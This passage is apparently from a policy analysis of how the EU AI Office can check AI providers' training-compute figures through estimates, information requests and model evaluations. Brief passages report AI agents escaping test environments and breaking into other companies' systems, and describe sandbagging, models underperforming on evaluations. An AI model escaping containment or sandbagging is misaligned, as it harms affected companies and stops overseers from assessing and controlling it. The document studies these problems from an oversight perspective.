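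The reported hours may be incomplete. DeepSeek says they exclude earlier research and small test runs, most of which the Commission does not count anyway. In post-training, DeepSeek also transferred reasoning skills to V3 from its R1 series of models. The Commission does not count the training of the R1 models, but it does count the generation of training data with them if the data is not public, and DeepSeek's table of costs has no separate line for that. This is unlikely to matter here, because V3 would need another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the reported total, to reach the threshold.

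### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, close to the threshold

The same company's next large model leaves much less room. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and that it pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3% below the threshold and counts only pre-training. Rounding in the inputs makes the result uncertain by almost as much. The 49 billion could be from 48.5 to 49.5 billion and the 33 trillion from 32.5 to 33.5 trillion, so the result lies between about 9.5 and 9.9 × 10^24.

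The second method needs chip-hours, which the report's chapter on pre-training does not give. V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours on the same chips as V3 and at the speed that V3's figures imply. If the AI Office learned that it had actually taken 12 million chip-hours on H800s, it would have good reason to ask what the additional 4.1 million or so were used for.

Most of what the formula omits would push the figure up. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on texts of up to a million tokens, which increases the compute needed for attention, although it also designed the model to limit that increase. The correction for Llama 3.1 405B was about 6%, and half of that would take V4-Pro over the threshold. However, if the 49 billion parameters include the roughly 0.9 billion in the table that turns tokens into numbers, the formula overstates the compute by almost 2%, because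 the model only looks up entries in that table.

The answer depends on post-training and on which parts of it the Commission's guidelines exclude. DeepSeek first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding. It then used a form of distillation, training a single model to imitate all the specialists. On a plain reading of the guidelines, this final step counts but the training of the specialists does not, because they are parent models used in distillation. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general rule that providers should count whatever contributed to capabilities, since a good part of the model's ability came from training the specialists.

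V4-Pro needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP beyond pre-training to reach the threshold, or roughly 240,000 chip-hours at V3's speed. That is nearly fifty times what DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training, so V4-Pro may not have used that much. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute was used for post-training, and the same share for V4-Pro would bring its total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro is probably over the threshold if the specialists' compute counts, but it could be on either side if not.

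DeepSeek has published V4's weights, so V4-Pro may qualify for the open-source exemption. If it does, DeepSeek must give the AI Office technical documentation for it only if its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, partly because they expected 10^25 to cover too many models that are no longer at the frontier. At 10^26, the uncertainty about V4-Pro's compute would not affect whether DeepSeek has to provide the documentation.

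### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports R is therefore telling the AI Office that the true value lies between 0.7R and 1.3R. The margin applies to the whole estimate, not to each input.

| Reported figure (FLOP) | Range the margin allows (FLOP) | Position of the true value |
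|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 | Could just reach the threshold |
| 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Either side |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 | Almost certainly above |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^25 | Above the threshold |

A reported 7.7 × 10^24 is therefore compatible with a true value of 10^25, because 1.3 times 7.7 is 10.01. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold even when the estimate is within the permitted margin. The Commission asks for two significant figures in a notification, which suggests more precision than the estimate has to have.

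The provider has to report its honest estimate and document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. A provider that calculates 1.0 × 10^25 cannot use the margin to report 7.8 × 10^24.

But the 30% margin makes a dishonest figure harder to prove. If the AI Office reconstructs 1.0 × 10^25 and the provider reported 7.8 × 10^24, the provider can answer that its estimate was within the margin and made in good faith. To disprove good faith, the Office would need internal evidence, such as an earlier company spreadsheet with the higher number.

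The Commission explains the margin partly by the difficulty of estimating compute before training ends. That is a good reason for a generous margin in an early notification, but a weaker one after training, when the provider has its job logs and knows how many tokens the model processed. The guidelines still do not set a smaller margin for the final figure.

The margin also limits what comparing two estimates can show. If the true value is 10^25, an honest estimate may be as low as 7.7 × 10^24 or as high as 1.4 × 10^25, so two estimates can both comply even if one is almost twice the other.

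### How far cross-checking can go

The guidelines require providers to report compute by only one method, but Erben and colleagues recommend reporting it by both so that the regulator can compare the results. Across 23 models for which both calculations were possible, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study gives a factor of two as the usual maximum, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. It treats a difference of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence that the provider has broken the rules.

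An alarm set at a tenfold difference would catch gross errors and carelessly invented figures, but would be of little use near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 5 × 10^24. Even if one method gave the AI Office the true figure and the other gave the false one, the two would differ only by a factor of four. It would make more sense to ask for an explanation whenever the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, or whenever they fall on different sides of 10^25.

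For the final figure, the study suggests the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which gives more weight to the lower one. This is a poor choice for a threshold rule. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24. Using the harmonic mean would put the model below the 10^25 threshold and exempt the provider, who supplied both estimates, from the strictest duties. In a case like this, it would be better to find out why the methods disagree.

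Energy use can provide a third estimate. A chip like the H800 draws up to about 700 watts, so V3's 2.788 million chip-hours correspond to roughly two gigawatt-hours, plus the energy used by the rest of the servers and the cooling. If the data centre's meter showed ten gigawatt-hours for a hall used only for this training over those two months, the reported chip-hours would look too low. This check requires metered energy, but Annex XI lets a provider without that data estimate energy use from the compute, and such an estimate can't independently confirm the compute claim.

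The study is frank about the limit of all these comparisons, which is that they cannot detect fraudulent reporting. A regulator can compare a provider's statements with each other. To verify them directly, it or a third party that it trusts would need access to the hardware. The study also gives providers a list of records to keep for a regulator:

- the number and type of chips assigned to each phase of training
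- the utilisation, both as measured and as predicted from smaller test runs
- the method of estimation, with its assumptions
- the duration of training
- the architecture, including how many parameters are active at a time

These records would make a false claim harder to produce, since the provider would have to alter all of them consistently, but they would all still come from the provider. Complete logs would be harder to fake than summaries, but in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues consider it unwieldy to submit a log for each chip. They suggest that regulators accept averages instead. That is practical, but the AI Office would then be checking the provider's own calculations and would have to use an information request to get the underlying logs.

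Evidence from someone other than the provider would be more useful. Erben and colleagues discuss inferring compute from a model's performance, which would not depend on the provider's records. They also point to employees, whom EU law protects if they report a breach, but they give most attention to cloud companies, whose billing and machine-monitoring records already contain much of what a regulator would want to know. These records give only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, and a customer can evade even that limit by splitting its training between several cloud companies.

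The study estimates that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it finds no clear basis in the AI Act for demanding data from cloud companies. It therefore considers a voluntary arrangement in which the developer asks its cloud company for the usage data and gives it to the regulator as proof of its claim. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might welcome this, because its own documentation cannot prove the figure, but one that reported only half its chip-hours would presumably not ask for the data.

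## Information requests to the provider

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand records that a dishonest developer would not volunteer. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider that refuses or lies.

### How a request works

The European Commission's *Article 91* (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026) allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. It does not expressly require the provider to answer questions in that dialogue. The Office can still use the dialogue to find out which compute records the provider keeps and how it measures utilisation, and then tailor its request accordingly. But the dialogue also warns a dishonest provider while the provider is still free to delete its logs. If the Office already suspects a false figure, it would do better to send the request straight away.

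The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a period for the answer, and indicate the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum for that period. A provider can export a list of its chips in a day or two but may need weeks to reconstruct the token counts of an abandoned training run, so a request about compute could sensibly set more than one deadline.

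The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission may do so if the panel gives good reasons and access to the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. Panel members who suspect that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could therefore try to get the compute figures before deciding whether to issue a qualified alert.

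The provider or its representative must answer. A company must answer through the people who can represent it by law or under its statutes. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send, even if the Singapore company's lawyers in Brussels pass on a false chip count. Article 91 has no equivalent rule for answers sent by an authorised representative, but Article 101 allows fines only against providers, so the representative cannot be fined under it for passing on the provider's false figure.

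### Records that count as "additional information"

Under Article 91(1), the Commission can request the documentation the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess the provider's compliance. The documentation contains the compute claim. The Commission can request job logs, cloud invoices and power readings only as additional information.

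The phrase "any additional information" favours the Commission. It covers information beyond the documentation and excludes no type of record, as long as the information helps to assess compliance. Records of how a provider calculated its compute meet that condition, because nobody can tell whether the documented figure is correct without them. The law firm Orrick (2024) compares the phrase with the Commission's practice in competition cases, where "any additional information" can mean hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts.

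Article 91 applies wherever a record is stored. The provider has to supply the information, and it can send a file from a server in Kuala Lumpur as easily as from one in Brussels. Another country's law may forbid it to do so, a separate problem that courts have dealt with in cases on data stored abroad.

Article 91 probably lets the Commission demand raw files, such as job logs. A provider could object that the article distinguishes "documentation" from "information", and that it therefore owes the Commission only answers, such as a one-page summary of the logs. But in *Orkem* (374/87, 1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the Commission's power to request "necessary information" lets it demand existing documents in a company's possession. The judgment concerned a different regulation, but the wording is close enough that the Court would probably read Article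 91 in the same way.

The three kinds of record are not equally easy to get:

- **Job logs.** The provider can hardly say that it does not have them, unless it has deleted them.
- **Cloud invoices.** The provider may object that they also cover other products, but it can black out prices and unrelated services and leave the chip-hours.
- **Power readings.** A developer that rents its chips may never have received them.

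The Singapore company probably has no meter data from the building in Malaysia. Article 91 does not expressly require a provider to obtain information from others, but the provider's general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3) arguably requires it to ask the operator, at least if its contract entitles it to the data. If the operator refuses, the provider can truthfully and completely answer that it does not have the readings.

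### Necessity, proportionality and confidentiality

The Court of Justice has interpreted necessity broadly in competition cases. In *SEP* (C-36/92 P, 1994), it required only that the Commission could reasonably see a connection between the information and the suspected infringement when it made the request. Article 78(2) of the AI Act, part of the Act's confidentiality rules, is stricter. It allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, and a provider will rely on the word "strictly".

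How much information the Commission can justify requesting will depend on how close the model's compute is to the threshold. If a provider has notified a model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and accepts all the duties, it matters little whether the true figure is 2.5 × 10^26 or 3.5 × 10^26, and a demand for raw logs would be hard to justify. A request for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's post-training records would be easier to justify, because they could determine which duties apply.

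Article 91 mentions proportionality only for requests that come from the panel, but the Commission must respect it in everything it does. Asking for a log for every chip would be excessive, but the averages that Erben and colleagues suggested would leave the Office dependent on the provider's arithmetic. It would be better to ask for totals for the whole run and, once the Office has them, for raw logs from ten days that it picks. A provider that had reported only half its chip-hours would then have to falsify the logs for the whole run in advance, or quickly falsify those for the ten days the Office picked.

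An information request may impose some burden on the provider. In *Qualcomm* (C-466/19 P, 2021), the Court of Justice upheld a demanding request to the American chip maker Qualcomm, which had complained about the work involved.

Confidentiality is a weak reason for refusing a request. Job logs can reveal things competitors would like to know, such as how many chips a company has and which experiments failed, but Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, secure the data and delete it when it is no longer needed. In *SEP*, a Dutch electricity company had withheld a gas contract because it feared that another supplier, partly owned by the Dutch state, would learn the terms. The Court limited the Commission's freedom to pass the contract on to the Dutch authorities, but the company still had to give it to the Commission.

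Legal advice is a partial exception. Orrick explains that the Commission cannot collect a company's correspondence with outside lawyers in competition cases, but this protection covers only lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a provider could withhold a Paris law firm's memo on whether its model crosses the threshold, but not one from a firm in New York or Beijing.

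### How precise a request has to be

The leading case is *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016). The Commission suspected cement makers of running a cartel and sent HeidelbergCement, a German producer, a very long questionnaire. The Commission's explanation referred to restrictions on trade, market sharing, price coordination and related practices in markets for cement and related products. The Court of Justice annulled the decision requesting the information because the reasons were too brief, vague and generic.

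The Court reasoned that a company, and later a judge, can tell whether information is necessary only by comparing it with the purpose of the request. If the purpose is vague, almost any question appears to serve it. The Commission does not have to disclose its evidence or set out a full legal analysis, but it must make clear what it suspects. The stage of the investigation also mattered, because the Commission sent the questionnaire more than two years after its first inspections, when it should have been able to say more about what it suspected.

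Article 91(4) requires a request to contain nearly the same information as the competition rules behind that judgment, so the reasoning should carry over. If the Office sends ten pages of questions about chips, it would be safer to state the purpose as "to establish whether the cumulative training compute of model X exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and whether the figure in its technical documentation is correct" than as "to assess compliance with the AI Act", which is too general. The Office could ask a first question in general terms, but once it has the documentation and has found an inconsistency, it should identify the numbers that do not match.

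*Orkem* also affects how the AI Office can phrase its questions. The Court held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. The AI Office can therefore ask "How many chip-hours did the run take?", but asking "Did you leave out the second cluster to stay below the threshold?" invites a refusal. The answer to the first question would also be more useful.

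It is less clear how a provider could challenge a request. Under competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it must answer one made by formal decision, which it can contest in court immediately. Article 91 has only one kind of request, which the provider must answer even if the Commission sends it as a letter. A provider could argue that such a letter is binding and can therefore be challenged immediately, or it could refuse to answer and contest the fine. The courts may have to decide whether a provider can challenge the letter itself.

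The Commission's detailed procedural rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, apply only to model evaluations and to proceedings that may end in a fine, according to Article 1 of the text published on EUR-Lex. The regulation covers access to the file, confidential information and limitation periods, and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. A provider that receives an ordinary information request therefore has to rely on Article 91, Article 78 and general EU law.

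### A model request about compute

A request can be short if each item tests a particular part of the calculation. The letters in the table come from the two formulas, C = N × L × H × U (chips, time, peak speed and utilisation) and C ≈ 6 × P × D (parameters per token and tokens processed).

| What to request | What it tests | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips in each phase of training, by site and date | N and H | A second cluster left out, or a change of chip during the run |
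| List of jobs with start, end, number of chips and purpose, and raw logs for days the Office picks | N and L | Hours missing from the total |
| Tokens processed per second, number format, and method of calculating utilisation | U, and the peak speed used for H | Utilisation measured against the wrong peak speed |
| Configuration files of the released model | P | A wrong count of active parameters |
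| Tokens processed in each phase, including repeated passes | D | Size of the dataset given instead of the tokens processed |
| Steps, tokens and generated answers in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Compute after pre-training | A total that covers only the main run |
| Model used to generate synthetic data, all tokens it generated, and whether the data is public | Compute for synthetic data, about 2 × parameters × tokens | Discarded samples left out |
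| Earlier saved copies and other models from which the developer built this one | Which runs belong in the cumulative total | Merged models left out, or a counted run described as research |
| Invoices from every cloud company used in the period, and any power readings | Upper limit on N × L | Chip-hours that appear in no job log |
| Estimates made before and during training, with the budget papers | Good faith behind the 30% margin | An earlier and higher internal figure |

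The list of jobs needs a minimum job size, since a large developer may run thousands of small tests a week. The Office could ask for an individual entry for each job above 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, and one combined figure for all smaller jobs. Without the combined figure, a developer could divide a large job into many small ones and leave them all out.

Suppose a provider reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 5 million hours on H100 chips at 45% of their 16-bit peak speed. The two statements agree:

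5 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.45 ≈ 8.0 × 10^24

However, its invoices show 7.5 million H100 hours in the same period. The other 2.5 million may have gone into serving customers, failed experiments or another model, none of which count towards this model's total. But if just half of them went into this model at the same utilisation, they would add 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to the threshold. The Office can now ask what those 2.5 million hours were for, which the job logs should show.

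The Office does not need to send every provider the full list. For V4-Pro, it could first ask about post-training, synthetic data and the specialist models, because DeepSeek's published figures leave those parts open. A signatory of the Code of Practice should already have its hardware days on file. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests and more detailed ones.

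### What a request leaves out of reach

The Commission can address an Article 91 request only to the provider or its representative. It cannot send the same request to the cloud company that rented out the chips, even if that company also provides models, as Google and Microsoft do. The information must be necessary to assess the compliance of "the provider", which most naturally means the company that receives the request. A request to Microsoft about its own models would therefore be a poor way to obtain another developer's cloud bills.

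Reports from other people can help the Office decide what to ask the provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced several reporting tools when enforcement began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they include one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on a model. If an engineer reports the name of a second cluster, the Office can ask about it, though the provider still has to supply the records.

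Article 91 also does not let the Commission order a provider to preserve records. Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission require the largest platforms to keep documents it may need later. A model provider that routinely deletes its job logs after 90 days does not break Article 91 if the Commission asks for them a day later.

A request partly makes up for this once the provider receives it. A provider that deletes logs after the Commission has asked for them can no longer answer completely, and so risks a fine. The Office should therefore ask first for the records that disappear soonest, even if the rest of its questions are not ready. It could also ask how long the provider keeps each type of record. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) describes a procedure in which the Commission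 follows an unanswered request with a second one before it considers a fine. Article 91 does not require a second request, and in a dispute over logs the extra weeks would favour the provider.

The third gap concerns providers that withhold information. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation (2022/2560), which covers companies that receive money from non-EU governments, has a rule for this. Under Article 16, the Commission can decide "on the basis of the facts available" if a company gives no answer or an incomplete or misleading one, and the result can be worse for the company than if it had cooperated.

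Under a rule like that, if the provider in the example refused to explain the 2.5 million hours, the Commission could assume that all of them went into the model, which would give about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Article 91 contains no such rule. The Commission can still use invoices, published figures and outside estimates as evidence, and it can give some weight to an unexplained refusal, but it has to prove its conclusion. If the figure is close to the threshold, a provider may prefer to pay a fine for not answering rather than hand over logs that show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

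### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 about three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv about two sets of requests. One concerned safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. It covered how they protect their models and infrastructure against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The other concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

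Reports differ on the number of recipients. Euractiv and a law-firm note on Mondaq give more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, while *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) give more than 30 for all the requests together. The figure for all requests is more likely to be right, because it roughly matches the numbers Virkkunen later gave in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*: about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright.

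The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed to TVN24 that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. She did not name the Chinese companies or say which questions they received, so it is not known whether any had to answer the safety questions.

Accounts also disagree about when the requests went out. The note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak reported on 26 August that they had already been sent. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, gives Monday 24 August. This fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv two days later that the Commission had acted that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post she published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

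According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, that would mean the recipients were free not to answer. The Mondaq note describes a similar simple request in the AI Act, but only for the AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75(1). For models, under the European Commission's text of Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, whatever the letter's title. Before August, Virkkunen also said in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office* that requests for information would become mandatory once the powers applied.

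By 9 November, every company that received the safety questions had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* (Diário de Notícias). The Commission has not published the answers. On 6 November, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which incidents had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

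ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) gives the reason for the second round. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission is less likely to learn about missing compute from outsiders, because a hacked company may notice a break-in and report it, but nobody outside the developer and its suppliers is likely to notice 2 million missing chip-hours.

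No request is publicly known to have concerned training compute. The nearest hint is Mätzler's statement that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers need a compute figure to do that properly, but this does not show that the Office asked for one in its letters.

In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. According to Uuk's summary, the groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Office would need staff who can interpret job logs as well as lawyers who can request them. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of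 its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

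## What evaluating the model reveals about its training

When a provider's answers leave its compute figure in doubt, the AI Office can examine the model itself. An evaluation measures a model's capabilities well, but it is a poor way to find out how much computation went into training, because a finished model contains no record of how long its developer trained it.

### When the Office may evaluate a model

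The European Commission's *Article 92* (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026) gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may assess whether a provider complies with the AI Act if the information the Office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks from a model with systemic risk, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a qualified alert.

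In a dispute about compute, the Office will usually have to evaluate the model on the ground of checking compliance. The other ground, investigating risks, covers only models with systemic risk, and if a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the dispute is about whether its model belongs in that category. The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, and a false figure in the technical documentation is itself a breach. If an open-source developer is exempt from documentation, the possible breach is failing to submit a notification.

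The Office therefore has to request information first, and the Act does not define "insufficient". A provider that leaves out half its job logs has clearly given insufficient information. It is less clear whether complete and consistent records are insufficient if the provider wrote all of them itself. The Office could argue that they are because it cannot verify them, and the provider would answer that the Office's suspicion does not mean any information is missing. The Office would have a better case if it could point to a specific discrepancy, such as 2.5 million chip-hours on an invoice that are not accounted for in the job logs.

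The Office must consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but does not need the Board's consent. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before asking for access. Article 92 describes that dialogue as a way to learn about internal testing and safeguards, so compute records are not an obvious subject for it.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not exclude this, but it applies to providers, so the Office would first have to decide whether the developer of an unreleased model is a provider.

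### The implementing act and the access it allows

Article 92(6) required the Commission to adopt detailed rules on evaluations. It published a draft and took comments from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), is dated 20 July.

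Article 92(3) mentions only access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing act has a longer list, and what the AI Office can establish about compute differs a good deal from item to item.

| Access | What it can establish about compute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API | Capability and speed, and from these a rough guess at compute | Nearly everything else |
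| Inspecting the system state while the model runs | Number of parameters the model uses for each token | Number of training tokens |
| Weights | Architecture and total parameters, and so the operations per token | Number of training tokens |
| Source code, if it includes training code and configuration | Planned batch size and number of steps, and so the planned tokens | Whether the run followed the plan |
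| Infrastructure that hosts the model | Chips that serve the model to users | Chips that trained it |
| Access at the level of the provider's employees | Possibly job logs and saved copies of the model | Whether access to a "model" extends that far |

The list does not mention training data, job logs or copies of the model saved during training. But the act describes the list as open-ended and requires providers to give access to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation.

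CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology trade association's response, called the access listed in the draft unlimited and disproportionate. The association wanted the Commission to treat access to a model as a last resort and to prefer APIs over deeper access. It objected most strongly to employee-level access, which in its view goes far beyond similar EU rules.

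The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) took the opposite view. The institute argued that the list clarifies Article 92(3) and would prevent long court battles over access, and that testers with only API access miss some systemic risks.

The Commission kept the broad list and did not add a preference for APIs to the final text. The list could still be challenged, because an implementing act cannot give the Commission powers that the AI Act does not. Access to weights looks fairly safe, since Article 92(3) expressly covers source code and companies guard both closely. Employee-level access is more open to challenge, especially if the Commission uses it to read training logs rather than to test the model.

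The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly and find others through a call for expressions of interest. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Under the final text, experts must also declare their interests, as the Future of Life Institute had asked, and providers can submit reasoned objections to an expert, as CCIA Europe had asked.

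Finding the experts may be harder than vetting them. Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models even thinner than the Office's own staff. The pool for a compute dispute is presumably smaller still, because people who test whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack may never have read the configuration of a large training run.

### What the Office can learn through an API

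With an API, an evaluator can send the model questions, score its answers and measure how fast they arrive. The speed gives some indication of the model's size, because a chip has to read every active parameter from memory to generate each new token. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes per second, so a dense model with 30 billion parameters of one byte each can produce at most about 110 tokens per second for a single user on one chip.

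If evaluators estimate a model's size from its speed, the provider can make it look smaller by spreading it over eight chips, or by having a small model draft the text while the large one only checks it, since both make the model faster. The Commission can set a minimum speed in its access decision, but the provider may then run the model on special hardware for the test. Even a perfect estimate of the model's size would not reveal how many tokens the developer trained it on.

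A model's capability reveals more about its training than its speed does. Scaling laws are empirical formulas that describe how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, data and compute. Loss helps to predict benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from a model's benchmark scores to estimate its pre-training compute. They think a regulator could use this to spot-check models that providers report as clearly below the threshold, and even to find undeclared training runs.

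The method comes with no stated margin of error. The margin is probably wide, because loss changes very slowly with compute. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) notes that loss falls logarithmically at best as compute grows.

Suppose that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, which is close to what early studies of language models found. The effect of more compute is then small:

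- Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%.
- Going from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers it by about 1.1%.

To tell 8 × 10^24 from 10^25 in this way, the Office would have to predict a model's loss to within about 1%, even though it may not know the developer's data and methods. It would also have to measure the loss, which requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, and many APIs do not provide them. Benchmark scores are easier to get but noisier. Erben and colleagues suggest combining several benchmarks into one score, which would reduce the noise but not make the curve steeper.

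### Why capability is a weak guide to compute

Even a precise measurement would not solve the larger problem that developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as a recent example of how better algorithms reduce the compute needed. V3 came out five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, in DeepSeek's own tests, matched or beat it on most benchmarks. Meta's model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and V3 about 3.3 × 10^24. An official who used Llama to estimate V3's compute would have arrived at more than ten times the reported figure, far above the threshold.

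A provider that under-reports its compute can defend itself by claiming that its engineers found a more efficient training method, which the Office will find hard to refute from the outside. Erben and colleagues point out that testing algorithmic efficiency at the frontier is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly.

Several other techniques also raise capability by more than the counted compute would suggest:

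- **Distillation.** A small model can acquire much of a larger model's ability, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger one.
- **Synthetic data.** Good generated data can make training more effective. If the data is public, the compute used to generate it does not count either.
- **Reasoning at the time of use.** Many recent models score higher when they can write out long chains of reasoning before answering. That takes compute, but it isn't training compute. An evaluator can partly correct for this by limiting the length of the reasoning.

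All of these make estimates too high, so the Office would risk accusing an honest provider. Estimates could also be too low if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A provider that wants a model to look small could train it to do badly on well-known benchmarks. Models might also sandbag without the provider intending it. The Future of Life Institute cites an April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

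The implementing act lets the European Commission require a provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access, so that the provider cannot watch the tests and adjust the model. CCIA Europe had asked the Commission to drop this power, arguing that providers need logs to meet their cybersecurity duties. The final text allows its use only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

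A capability estimate is therefore a reason to investigate further, but hardly ever proof. If a model performs at the frontier and its provider reports 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the Office should ask how the provider achieved this with so little compute. Benchmark scores can't settle whether a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP was actually trained with more than 10^25.

### What the weights show

The weights determine P, the number of active parameters and one of the two inputs to the architecture-based formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D. An expert who has the weights and the code to run them can count the parameters and see how the model is built. If it is a mixture-of-experts model, the expert can also run text through it and observe how many sub-networks process each token. The expert would therefore notice if the provider had understated P.

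No established test can recover the other number, the training token count D, from a model's weight files. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has weight files of the same size as a model of the same design trained on 30 trillion.

Even so, the Office can work out from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published weights that pre-training alone would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens. For pre-training, the only remaining question is whether DeepSeek's reported figure of 33 trillion is right. To do the same calculation for a closed model, the Office would need an access decision or a truthful answer to an information request.

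Comparing weights can also show whether two models come from the same pre-training run. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a new version built on an old base model will closely resemble it, while a model trained from scratch will not. The AI Office could therefore use this comparison to test a provider's claim that a new version qualifies for the August 2027 deadline for older models. If the weights of the two versions have nothing in common, the claim is probably false.

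### Whether "source code" includes the training code

Training code and its configuration files would supply the missing number, or at least the planned one. Developers feed data to a model in batches, and the number of tokens is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps. In an experiment by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, the batch size was 491,520 tokens and the training took 18,000 steps:

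491,520 × 18,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10^9 tokens

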